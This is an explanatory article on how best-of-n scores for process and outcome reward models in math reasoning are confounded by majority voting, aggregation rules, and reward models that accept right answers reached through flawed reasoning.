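# Confounds in best-of-n evaluation of process and outcome reward models

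## What does a best-of-n score measure?

Best-of-n evaluation tests reward models, which score the output of other language models. A language model writes n solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one without access to the reference answer, and the tester keeps the solution with the highest score. The best-of-n score is the share of problems in a benchmark for which the kept solution's final answer is right. Researchers run the test mostly on mathematics problems. They often take a high score as a sign that the reward model can distinguish sound reasoning from unsound, but the score also depends on several things that have little to do with reasoning.

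### Generators and reward models

The generator is the language model that writes the solutions (many papers call it the "policy model"). It writes its reasoning in steps, usually one per line, and finishes with an answer. Because it picks its words partly at random, eight attempts at one problem can reason in eight different ways and reach several different answers.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score and learns from whether final answers are correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an influential early ORM in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. For each training problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, they drew 100 solutions from a generator, labelled each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, they drew 100 solutions to each new problem and returned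 the one the second model ranked highest. They noted that a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still be labelled right.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on step labels and scores each step of a solution. A ten-step solution gets ten scores, so researchers must combine them into one number to rank it against other solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other researchers use the lowest score, the mean or the last score, and the choice can change the result.

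### Where step labels come from

A program can easily check a final answer, but steps are harder to check. The most direct method is to pay people to read them. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), and released about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions as PRM800K. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had earlier asked less of annotators, who marked only the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then labelled the steps before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. Even so, they collected only 1,560 labelled solutions.

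Monte Carlo labels replace the annotators with sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model, the "completer", finish it N times from there. They then compared the N final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the reference answer $a^*$. This yields either a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, or a soft label, which is the share that succeed:

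$$y_{\text{hard}} = \max_j \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels.

A language model can also judge a solution by identifying the first bad step. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to do this on questions from 14 subjects, then checked a small sample by hand. They agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. When they removed the definitions of good and bad steps and the reference answer from the judge's prompt, agreement on the solutions it had passed fell from 83% to 7%. Most step labels still come from annotators or sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM*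 (2026).

An annotator or a judge marks whether a step is correct, while a Monte Carlo label estimates how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from that point (its value, in reinforcement learning terms). The two can disagree. If a solution contains the error 7 × 8 = 54 and one of eight continuations repairs it, the soft label for that step is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, which marks the step as correct. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that all eight continuations fail, both the soft and hard labels are 0. In each case, the label depends as much on the completer's skill as on the step.

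Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, stress this distinction, and their data suggest that it matters in practice. They labelled 860,000 solutions both by Monte Carlo sampling and with a judge model, and kept only the roughly 40% where the two methods agreed on the location of the error. Noise in both methods must account for some of the disagreement.

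The distinction also makes the two types of reward model harder to separate. Cobbe and colleagues trained their ORM to predict success after every token, a small unit of text that a language model writes, and described the result as a value function. A PRM with Monte Carlo labels learns to predict much the same quantity, also from final answers. Human labels can also depend on whether a step helps reach the correct solution. For Uesato and colleagues, major mistakes included any step that a solver would have to undo to get there.

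### Rules for picking an answer

Take one problem with reference answer $a^*$, and n sampled solutions with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and reward-model scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Single-sample accuracy, also written pass@1, is what the generator achieves with no selection at all, and on this problem the pool gives the estimate

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

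Majority voting (maj@n) ignores the scores and returns the most frequent answer:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{maj}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The method requires final answers that a program can compare, so it works for numbers and multiple choice but not for proofs.

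Best-of-n ignores the frequencies and returns the answer of the top-scored solution:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{bon}} = a_k, \quad k = \arg\max_i r_i$$

Weighted voting uses both. It adds up the scores behind each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{wv}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

For each of these rules, accuracy is the share of problems on which the returned answer equals $a^*$. The last quantity, pass@n, is the share of problems where at least one of the n solutions has the right answer. It involves no selection, and it is an upper bound on the accuracy of any selector working on the same pool.

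Researchers often estimate pass@n from a larger pool. With N solutions of which c are right, the unbiased estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \binom{N-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

which is one minus the chance of drawing n wrong solutions without replacement. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-c/N)^n$ comes out too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. With three right solutions out of eight, for instance, the proper estimate of pass@2 is 64.3% and the shortcut gives 60.9%.

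The rules can disagree completely. Here is an invented pool of eight solutions to a problem whose right answer is 12.

| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Three of the eight solutions give the correct answer, 12, so single-sample accuracy is 3/8. Majority voting returns 15, which has four votes to 12's three. Best-of-n returns 9 because the one solution with that answer has the highest score, 0.95. Weighted voting returns 12, whose scores sum to 2.0, compared with 1.6 for 15 and 0.95 for 9. Pass@8 counts the problem as solved because at least one solution gives 12.

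The reward model in this example does better than chance, scoring the right solution higher in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of a right and a wrong solution. Best-of-n still fails because it selects only the highest-scoring solution, so one overrated wrong solution is enough to make it return a wrong answer. Weighted voting can still return the right answer despite one such error, but its result depends on the scale of the scores. Adding 1 to every score leaves the best-of-n answer at 9 but changes the weighted-voting answer from 12 to 15, which then wins by 5.6 to 5.0.

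Best-of-n is therefore a test of ranking within one problem. A reward model can do reasonably well on other measures and still do poorly on this one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over the whole dataset but only 0.27 within a prompt, since much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the replies were good or all were poor. Ties made selection harder still, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two replies to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons.

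### Headroom and the recovered share

A raw best-of-n score is hard to interpret without knowing what was available in the pool. Headroom is the gap between the ceiling and the vote, pass@n minus maj@n. It is the most that a reward model could add to voting. The recovered share is the part of that gap which the reward model closes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{best-of-}n - \text{maj@}n}{\text{pass@}n - \text{maj@}n}$$

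Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. On average, pass@8 was 74.7% and maj@8 was 66.2%, which leaves 8.5 points of headroom. Their largest PRM, with 72 billion parameters, reached 69.3%, which is 3.1 points above majority voting and about 36% of the headroom. This share is negative when a reward model does worse than majority voting, and undefined when the headroom is zero.

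Average headroom hides large differences between benchmarks. In the same experiment, headroom was 1.4 points on GSM8K, or about 18 of its 1,319 test problems, and 16.7 points on MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions. Some of the MMLU STEM headroom probably consists of lucky answers with no sound reasoning behind them for a reward model to detect. MMLU questions have four options, so eight blind guesses would include the right one 90% of the time.

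Large headroom does not mean that a reward model will gain much. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video reasoning, found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between headroom and the gain over voting. On one benchmark with about 11 points of headroom, the gain was 9.4.

Other papers measure the same kind of share from a different floor, and the choice of floor greatly affects the result. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the generator's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Landesberg starts from a random pick, and by that measure the GPT-5 judge recovered 21%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses no floor and reports the remaining distance to the ceiling, which would be 5.4 points for the 72-billion-parameter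 PRM above.

The choice of baseline can make a method look much more effective. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions, using a method that decided how to answer from the agreement among samples, with no reward model. For a Qwen model, the method captured 18.2% of the available gain over single-sample accuracy, but only 0.8% of the available gain over a plain vote across 64 samples.

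### Why the test is popular, and what it leaves unobserved

Best-of-n evaluation is easy to run. A laboratory can sample a pool of solutions once and reuse it for every new reward model, and grading requires only the list of final answers. Checking the reasoning takes far more work: Uesato and colleagues had annotators go through solutions to 200 problems for each of ten systems. The test also resembles a real use of reward models, since generating several answers and keeping the best is, according to Zhou and colleagues, the most common way to use extra computation on a question. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-n selection as the main early use of PRMs.

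Best-of-n accuracy remains a standard test for new reward models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) averages it over five values of n from 8 to 128 and reports single-sample accuracy alongside it. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) uses values of n from 1 to 128 on three benchmarks. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports best-of-8 accuracy together with majority voting and pass@8. This is more useful because readers can then calculate what share of the possible gain the reward model recovers.

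None of these numbers measures whether the reasoning steps are correct. Two systems with similar final-answer accuracy can make reasoning errors at very different rates. Uesato and colleagues compared two systems that both chose answers by majority vote. One, trained only on final-answer correctness, got 23.5% of GSM8K problems wrong. The other, trained to imitate human-written solutions, got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with right answers, annotators found reasoning errors in 19.8% for the first system and 11.4% for the second. The annotators often disagreed, so the size of that gap is approximate.

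A PRM can do worse on this test because it checks steps better. In the invented pool without the stray 9, best-of-n correctly returns 12. If the solution scored 0.9 reached 12 through two errors that cancel out, a PRM that detected them and lowered the score to 0.1 would be working as intended. But the top score would then be 0.7, best-of-n would return 15, and the test would record a failure.

Several things besides how well a reward model checks steps can therefore change its best-of-n score. Voting alone might have produced much of the gain. The reward model may respond to cues that merely accompany right answers. The score also depends on the strength of the generator, the rule for combining step scores, the size of n, and how closely the training solutions match the test solutions. A PRM and an ORM being compared may have had unequal training data. Some differences between reward models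 are small enough to be sampling noise.

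## How much of the gain would majority voting have delivered anyway?

Best-of-n gives a reward model several solutions to choose from, but the same solutions could be used for a majority vote without the reward model. When a paper compares best-of-n with a single sample, the gain therefore includes both what the reward model's scores contribute and what sampling n times and taking the most common answer would have achieved.

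In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team published figures that show how much a reward model gains over majority voting. They drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on seven benchmarks. On average, a single sample was right 57.4% of the time, the majority vote 62.5%, and the solution that a 72-billion-parameter ORM ranked highest 66.5%. The ORM thus gained 9.1 points over a single sample, but voting alone would have gained 5.1 of those points, or 56%, so the ORM added 4.0. Pass@8 was 72.8%, so the ORM closed 39% of the 10.3-point gap between majority voting and pass@8.

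The ORM's average advantage of 4.0 points over voting depends heavily on one benchmark, the multiple-choice MMLU STEM, where voting added 4.8 points and the ORM a further 13.7. Without MMLU STEM, the average advantage falls to 2.4 points. On the other six benchmarks, voting delivered between 59% and 77% of the total gain. Voting also takes almost no computation once the eight solutions exist, whereas the ORM, which has about ten times as many parameters as the generator, had to process all eight.

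A single-sample baseline makes a reward model look most useful when the generator is weak. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on expert solutions, without step labels. They reported that picking the best of 16 samples improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points over a random pick from the same 16, using a generator that solved only 38.4% of GSM8K problems in one attempt. Another version of the same model, trained with a less detailed reward, solved 85.8% in one attempt, and the reward model improved its accuracy by 3.0 points. They also compared picking by reward with voting for n from 2 to 16. Picking by reward did best when n was small, voting improved as n grew, and weighted voting did best overall.

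### When voting works

Voting works on a problem when the right answer is the one the generator gives most often, even if it gives that answer less than half the time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved how quickly the vote then becomes reliable. Suppose that answer 1 is right, that the generator gives answer k with probability $p_k$, and that the n solutions are independent. If $p_1$ is larger than every other $p_k$, then

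$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-n\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k}\right)^2}$$

Each wrong answer has one term, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The term for the most common wrong answer shrinks most slowly.

Suppose a generator gives the right answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. A vote among eight samples is right about 68% of the time if ties break at random, so voting adds 18 points over a single sample without a reward model. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything at n = 8, where its terms add up to more than 1, but it guarantees at least 79% accuracy at n = 64 and at least 96% at n = 128.

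Nguyen and colleagues also proved the reverse. If some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote is right is at most

$$e^{-n\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

Suppose the first two probabilities in the example were swapped, so that the right answer had 0.3 and a wrong one had 0.5. A single sample would then be right 30% of the time, but a vote among 128 samples would be right less than 4% of the time, even though the right answer would almost certainly be among them.

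Majority voting improves accuracy on problems where the correct answer is the most common one and reduces it on problems where a wrong answer is. It raises a benchmark's average score when the gains exceed the losses. A reward model can help most on the second kind of problem, but it can also do harm by selecting a wrong answer where the vote was right. The difference in problems solved between best-of-n and majority voting is the number that only best-of-n gets right minus the number that only majority voting gets right.

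### Reward models against the vote

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The solution their PRM picked was correct about 78% of the time, their ORM's pick about 72%, and the majority answer about 70%. The PRM therefore beat voting by about 8 points and the ORM by only about 2, though the two reward models were trained on different data.

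Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs that other groups released later, and these did much worse against the vote. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks for solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, where the vote scored 66.2% and left 8.5 points of headroom.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Difference from voting (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.6 | −4.6 | −54% |
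| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 62.0 | −4.2 | −49% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | −2.0 | −24% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 64.2 | −2.0 | −24% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 64.2 | −2.0 | −24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 64.3 | −1.9 | −22% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | −1.4 | −16% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9 | −1.3 | −15% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9 | −1.3 | −15% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | +1.4 | 16% |
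| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9 | +2.7 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | +3.1 | 36% |

The first nine rows are all PRMs, and all nine did worse than majority voting. Seven came from other groups, and Zhang and colleagues trained the other two on the public Math-Shepherd and PRM800K data. Training on PRM800K's human labels was not enough to outperform voting. Only the team's new PRMs and its ORM did better than voting. With 64 samples, on a partly different set of benchmarks, voting again outperformed every PRM with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

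In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a milder result with the same generator. They scored twelve PRMs on one shared pool of eight solutions per problem, using four of the seven benchmarks. The generator's greedy answer was right 66.7% of the time, the vote 68.7%, and the PRMs' picks between 68.3% and 70.1%. All twelve PRMs beat the greedy answer, by 1.6 to 3.4 points, but only nine beat the vote, while one tied with it and two did worse. The largest lead over the vote was 1.4 points, or 20% of the headroom.

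The choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference between the two studies. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Skywork-PRM-7B averages 69.0% on the four benchmarks that Ding and colleagues used, the same as majority voting. It scores lower than voting on the other three, with the largest gap on MMLU STEM (67.7% against 73.8%). The two teams also combined step scores differently, with Zhang and colleagues multiplying them and Ding and colleagues taking the lowest.

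Evidence from outside mathematics is mixed too. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* trained PRMs on synthetic logic problems with deliberately inserted errors, then ran best-of-8 on seven tasks that involve logic and language. With solutions from Qwen-2.5-7B, its PRM averaged 61.5% against 54.0% for voting and did better on six tasks. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than voting on four.

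For Llama, the paper reports an average of 57.4% for voting, below the PRM's 59.1%, but the seven voting scores it lists average 60.9%. One of those scores, 72.0% on a temporal reasoning task, is also impossible because pass@8 on that task was 60.4%. On the other six tasks, the PRM and voting nearly tie, averaging 59.5% and 59.1%.

### The best way to combine scores and votes

A reward model that loses to the vote may still know something that the vote does not take into account. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, worked out how an ideal selector would use both sources of information. Let q be the probability that the generator answers the question correctly, and m the number of distinct candidate answers. Under their assumptions, the best selector is a weighted vote in which a solution with score $r_i$ has the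 weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{P(r_i \mid \text{right})}{P(r_i \mid \text{wrong})} + \log \frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The first term is a log likelihood ratio, which compares how often correct and wrong solutions receive this score. The second term reflects the generator's reliability and is the weight a vote would have without the score.

If answer a is correct, every solution that reaches a is right and every other solution is wrong. The log probability of the whole pool is then a sum in which each solution that reaches a contributes $\log P(r_i \mid \text{right}) + \log q$ and each other solution contributes $\log P(r_i \mid \text{wrong}) + \log \frac{1-q}{m-1}$. The sum we would get if every solution were wrong is the same for every a, so subtracting it doesn't change which answer ranks first. After the subtraction, only the solutions that reach a contribute, and each contributes $w_i$.

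Majority voting is a special case of the ideal rule. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and all the weights are equal. The weights are also positive if the generator does better than a blind guess among the m answers. Best-of-n picks the same answer as the ideal selector when the top-scored solution's weight exceeds that of the rest of the pool combined. The ideal rule can count a poor solution against its answer, whereas ordinary weighted voting still adds a little support for that answer because PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1.

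As an invented example, suppose a question has four options and the generator has q = 0.4. The second term is then log(0.4 × 3 / 0.6) = log 2, or about 0.69. If a score of 0.9 is six times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones, a solution with that score has weight log 6 + log 2, or about 2.48. If a score of 0.2 is eight times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones, a solution with that score has weight log(1/8) + log 2, or about −1.39.

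If five solutions choose option B with a score of 0.2 each, and one chooses option C with a score of 0.9, majority voting returns B by five votes to one. Ordinary weighted voting also returns B, by 1.0 to 0.9. The ideal rule returns C, by 2.48 to −6.93, and each additional low-scored solution for B would widen the gap.

The assumptions behind the theorem are strong:

- Before any evidence arrives, every candidate answer is equally likely to be true.
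- Given the true answer, the solutions are independent of one another, and each score depends only on its own solution.
- Every wrong answer is equally likely.
- How likely a score is depends only on whether the solution's final answer is right.

The third assumption rules out popular wrong answers, which are what make majority voting fail. The second assumption, independence, is doubtful when several solutions share a mistake. A PRM that misses an error in one solution will probably miss it in another, so five high scores for the same flawed argument are not five independent pieces of evidence. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification.

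### What the combined rules add in practice

Nobody knows the true weights in advance, so Kuang and colleagues estimated them from questions with known answers. Their best version used the weight $\text{logit}(r_i) - \text{logit}(b)$, where logit(r) is log(r/(1−r)) and b is a threshold. A solution whose score $r_i$ is below b counts against its answer. They tested all 35 pairings of five generators with seven PRMs. On average, this calibrated vote matched the accuracy of ordinary weighted voting with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset.

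The table gives their MATH results for five of the PRMs with 32 samples per problem, averaged over the five generators. The last row uses a different voting baseline, so its numbers can safely be compared only with each other.

| PRM | Majority vote (%) | Best-of-32 (%) | Weighted vote (%) | Calibrated vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
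| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Best-of-32 beat the plain vote with four of the five PRMs, and the calibrated vote did best with all five. Negative weights seem to matter, because in a simpler version with the weight $r_i - b$, a search over thresholds $b$ from −1 to 1 found that the best value was positive for every generator. A positive threshold gives responses with rewards below $b$ a negative weight.

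Kuang and colleagues also tried to apply the theorem by estimating both of its terms directly, but with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B this reached only 60.2%, compared with 63.3% for the threshold version. Direct estimation is difficult partly because score distributions vary from question to question, and their estimates of q were off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs. When they replaced the PRM with simulated scores that followed the same distributions on every question, direct estimation outperformed the threshold version.

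They also tested VersaPRM, the PRM that Zeng and colleagues trained for many subjects, on eleven subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. With 16 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, majority voting averaged 54.6%, best-of-16 57.0%, weighted voting 57.7% and the calibrated vote 58.8%. The PRM helped most in law, where best-of-16 scored 45.3% and majority voting 35.8%. In health, best-of-16 was slightly worse than majority voting. Each subject had only about 100 test questions, so the results for single subjects are rough.

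*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines scores and votes without needing labelled questions. If you run best-of-n again on a fresh pool, the top-scored solution may well have a different answer. On about 175 of 500 mathematics problems, best-of-64 returned the right answer between 10% and 90% of the time. On many such problems, the right answer is still the one that best-of-n returns most often, so it makes sense to look for the answer that wins most often.

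Their method draws many small subsets from the pool, with replacement, takes the top-scored solution in each, and returns the answer chosen most often. The subsets have to be much smaller than the pool. If they were the same size, the pool's top-scored solution would appear in about 63% of them and be chosen in each of those, so the method would return the same answer as best-of-n. A subset size equal to the square root of the pool size works well.

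Rakhsha and colleagues paired three generators with two general-purpose ORMs on MATH500, with 128 samples per problem. Plain majority voting beat best-of-128 in five of the six pairings, by up to 9.1 points. Majority of the Bests, using the same ORM scores as best-of-128, beat plain majority voting in all six, by 2.1 to 4.6 points. The ORM scores therefore contained useful information that best-of-n failed to use. The experiments did not include PRMs, so it is unclear whether they would benefit as much.

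Majority of the Bests uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids the problems of scale that affect weighted voting. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, weighted voting with one of the ORMs scored 54.9%, compared with 76.2% for the plain majority vote and 77.4% for Majority of the Bests.

### Is best-of-n the purer test?

Despite all this, best-of-n is a reasonable choice because it isolates the reward model's own signal. Under best-of-n, a reward model that scores solutions at random will match single-sample accuracy, so any gain above that must come from the scores. Under weighted voting, a reward model that gives every solution the same score does as well as the majority vote, so it gets credit for a gain that comes from the voting.

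The results of Kuang and colleagues support this argument. The four PRMs that share a voting baseline differ by up to 9.1 points under best-of-32 but by only 3.4 under weighted voting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K is the clearest case. Its own picks scored 4.4 points below majority voting, but weighted voting with its scores was 0.3 points above, a result that on its own would hide how poor the picks were.

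But a reward model's scores can carry information without being worth using once the solutions exist. All 9.1 points that the 72-billion-parameter ORM gained over a single sample reflect information in its scores, but its gain over majority voting is only 4.0 points.

The frequency of the right answer affects best-of-n as well as voting. As Rakhsha and colleagues point out, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right solution outscores every wrong one. Having more right solutions raises the chance that one of them gets a very high score. Best-of-n can also understate a reward model's value because it ignores everything below the top score. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B beat majority voting by 1.2 points under best-of-32 and by 5.5 points with calibrated weights.

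A paper can avoid crediting a reward model with gains from voting alone by reporting the accuracy of a weighted or calibrated vote minus that of the plain vote on the same pool of solutions. By this measure, a reward model that gives every solution the same score has a gain of zero. The differences are often only a few points, so measuring them reliably takes more test problems.

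## Can a reward model raise the score without checking the reasoning?

A reward model that outperforms majority voting contributes something, but it may not be checking the reasoning. Because best-of-n evaluation grades only the final answer, a reward model can raise its score by using anything that tends to accompany right answers, such as a final answer it saw in training or the fluent prose a generator produces on familiar problems. It can also raise its score by accepting solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

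### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Many correct answers come with faulty reasoning, and the share is higher on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues had people check the steps in solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the correct answer. For ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts mark the first wrong step, if there was one, in 3,400 solutions from twelve generators. The table gives the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one wrong step. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are sets of very hard competition problems.

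| Problems | Zhang and colleagues, one generator (%) | Zheng and colleagues, twelve generators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4 | 51.8 |

These shares depend on what counts as an error. The ProcessBench annotators, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, could fault a step for a missing justification as well as for a miscalculation. The team kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions, so the shares describe the clearer cases. No generator was much worse than the others.

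Best-of-n can penalize a PRM for rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In an invented example, a generator solves a hard problem with sound reasoning 12% of the time, reaches the right answer despite an error 8% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. A perfect answer checker accepts only right answers, so it succeeds whenever a pool of eight contains one, which happens 83% of the time. A perfect step checker accepts only sound solutions. It finds one in 64% of pools and picks a solution at random in the other pools, so its best-of-8 score is 67%.

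If solutions needed sound reasoning as well as the right answer to count as correct, the step checker would beat the answer checker 64% to 50%, because 40% of the answer checker's picks contain an error. The step checker's penalty arises only when a pool contains a right answer with flawed reasoning and none with sound reasoning, so it should be small on easy problems. A real PRM also gives graded scores, so a solution with one small slip may still outrank the wrong ones.

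Selecting with a reward model does not remove the flawed solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the solutions that a 72-billion-parameter ORM selected on 90 problems from the AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Drawing more samples did not significantly reduce the share of right answers with faulty reasoning. Searches that a PRM guided step by step had the same problem, which is more surprising than with an ORM. Flawed solutions inflated pass@n the most, since one lucky solution is enough to count a problem as solved. Some of the headroom on hard benchmarks is therefore unavailable to a reward model that selects only solutions with sound reasoning.

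### How many flawed solutions do PRMs catch?

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRMs could locate the errors. The table shows the share of errors caught, averaged over the four problem sets. It also shows how often a PRM in the same study gave its lowest step score to the final step.

| PRM | Flawed solutions caught (%) | Lowest score on final step (%) |
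|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9 | 44.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 23.5 | 54.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 26.4 | 30.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4 | 52.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 38.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1 | 18.0 |

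Only the team's two new PRMs caught more than half on average. The averages are rough because they give the same weight to GSM8K, which has just seven such solutions, as to Omni-MATH, which has 259. Across all 521 solutions, the new PRMs caught about 56% and 66%.

A PRM can also catch errors by reporting them in nearly every solution. EurusPRM-Stage2 caught 27.4% of the flawed solutions, but it reported errors in 81% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions. The test is also strict in requiring a PRM to identify the first wrong step. A PRM that lowered its score one step too late would fail the test but still rank the solution lower in best-of-n.

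Researchers disagree about whether a reward model should reject these solutions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested their own reward models on the same 521 solutions and counted acceptance as correct because the final answers are right. PRMs did poorly by that standard, and those with 7 billion parameters did worse than those with 1.5 billion. The researchers argue that such solutions can recover from an early mistake, and that rejecting them is a fault when they do. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants only the answer, but it doesn't test whether a PRM checks steps.

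Letting flawed solutions through did not clearly help the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd caught 3.8% of the flawed solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K caught ten times as many, yet their best-of-8 scores differed by only 0.6 points. Across the nine older PRMs, the correlation between the share caught and the best-of-8 score is about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The two PRMs that caught the most also had the highest best-of-8 scores of any PRM. Leniency can raise the score in principle, but other differences between these models easily outweigh its effect.

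### Better at best-of-n, worse at finding errors

Zhang and colleagues isolated the question better by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of step labels and running each version on both kinds of test. ProcessBench reports an F1 score, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first wrong step and b is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. A PRM that passes every solution, or faults every solution, therefore scores near zero.

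| Step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 (%) | Flawed right-answer solutions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Judge model, same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |

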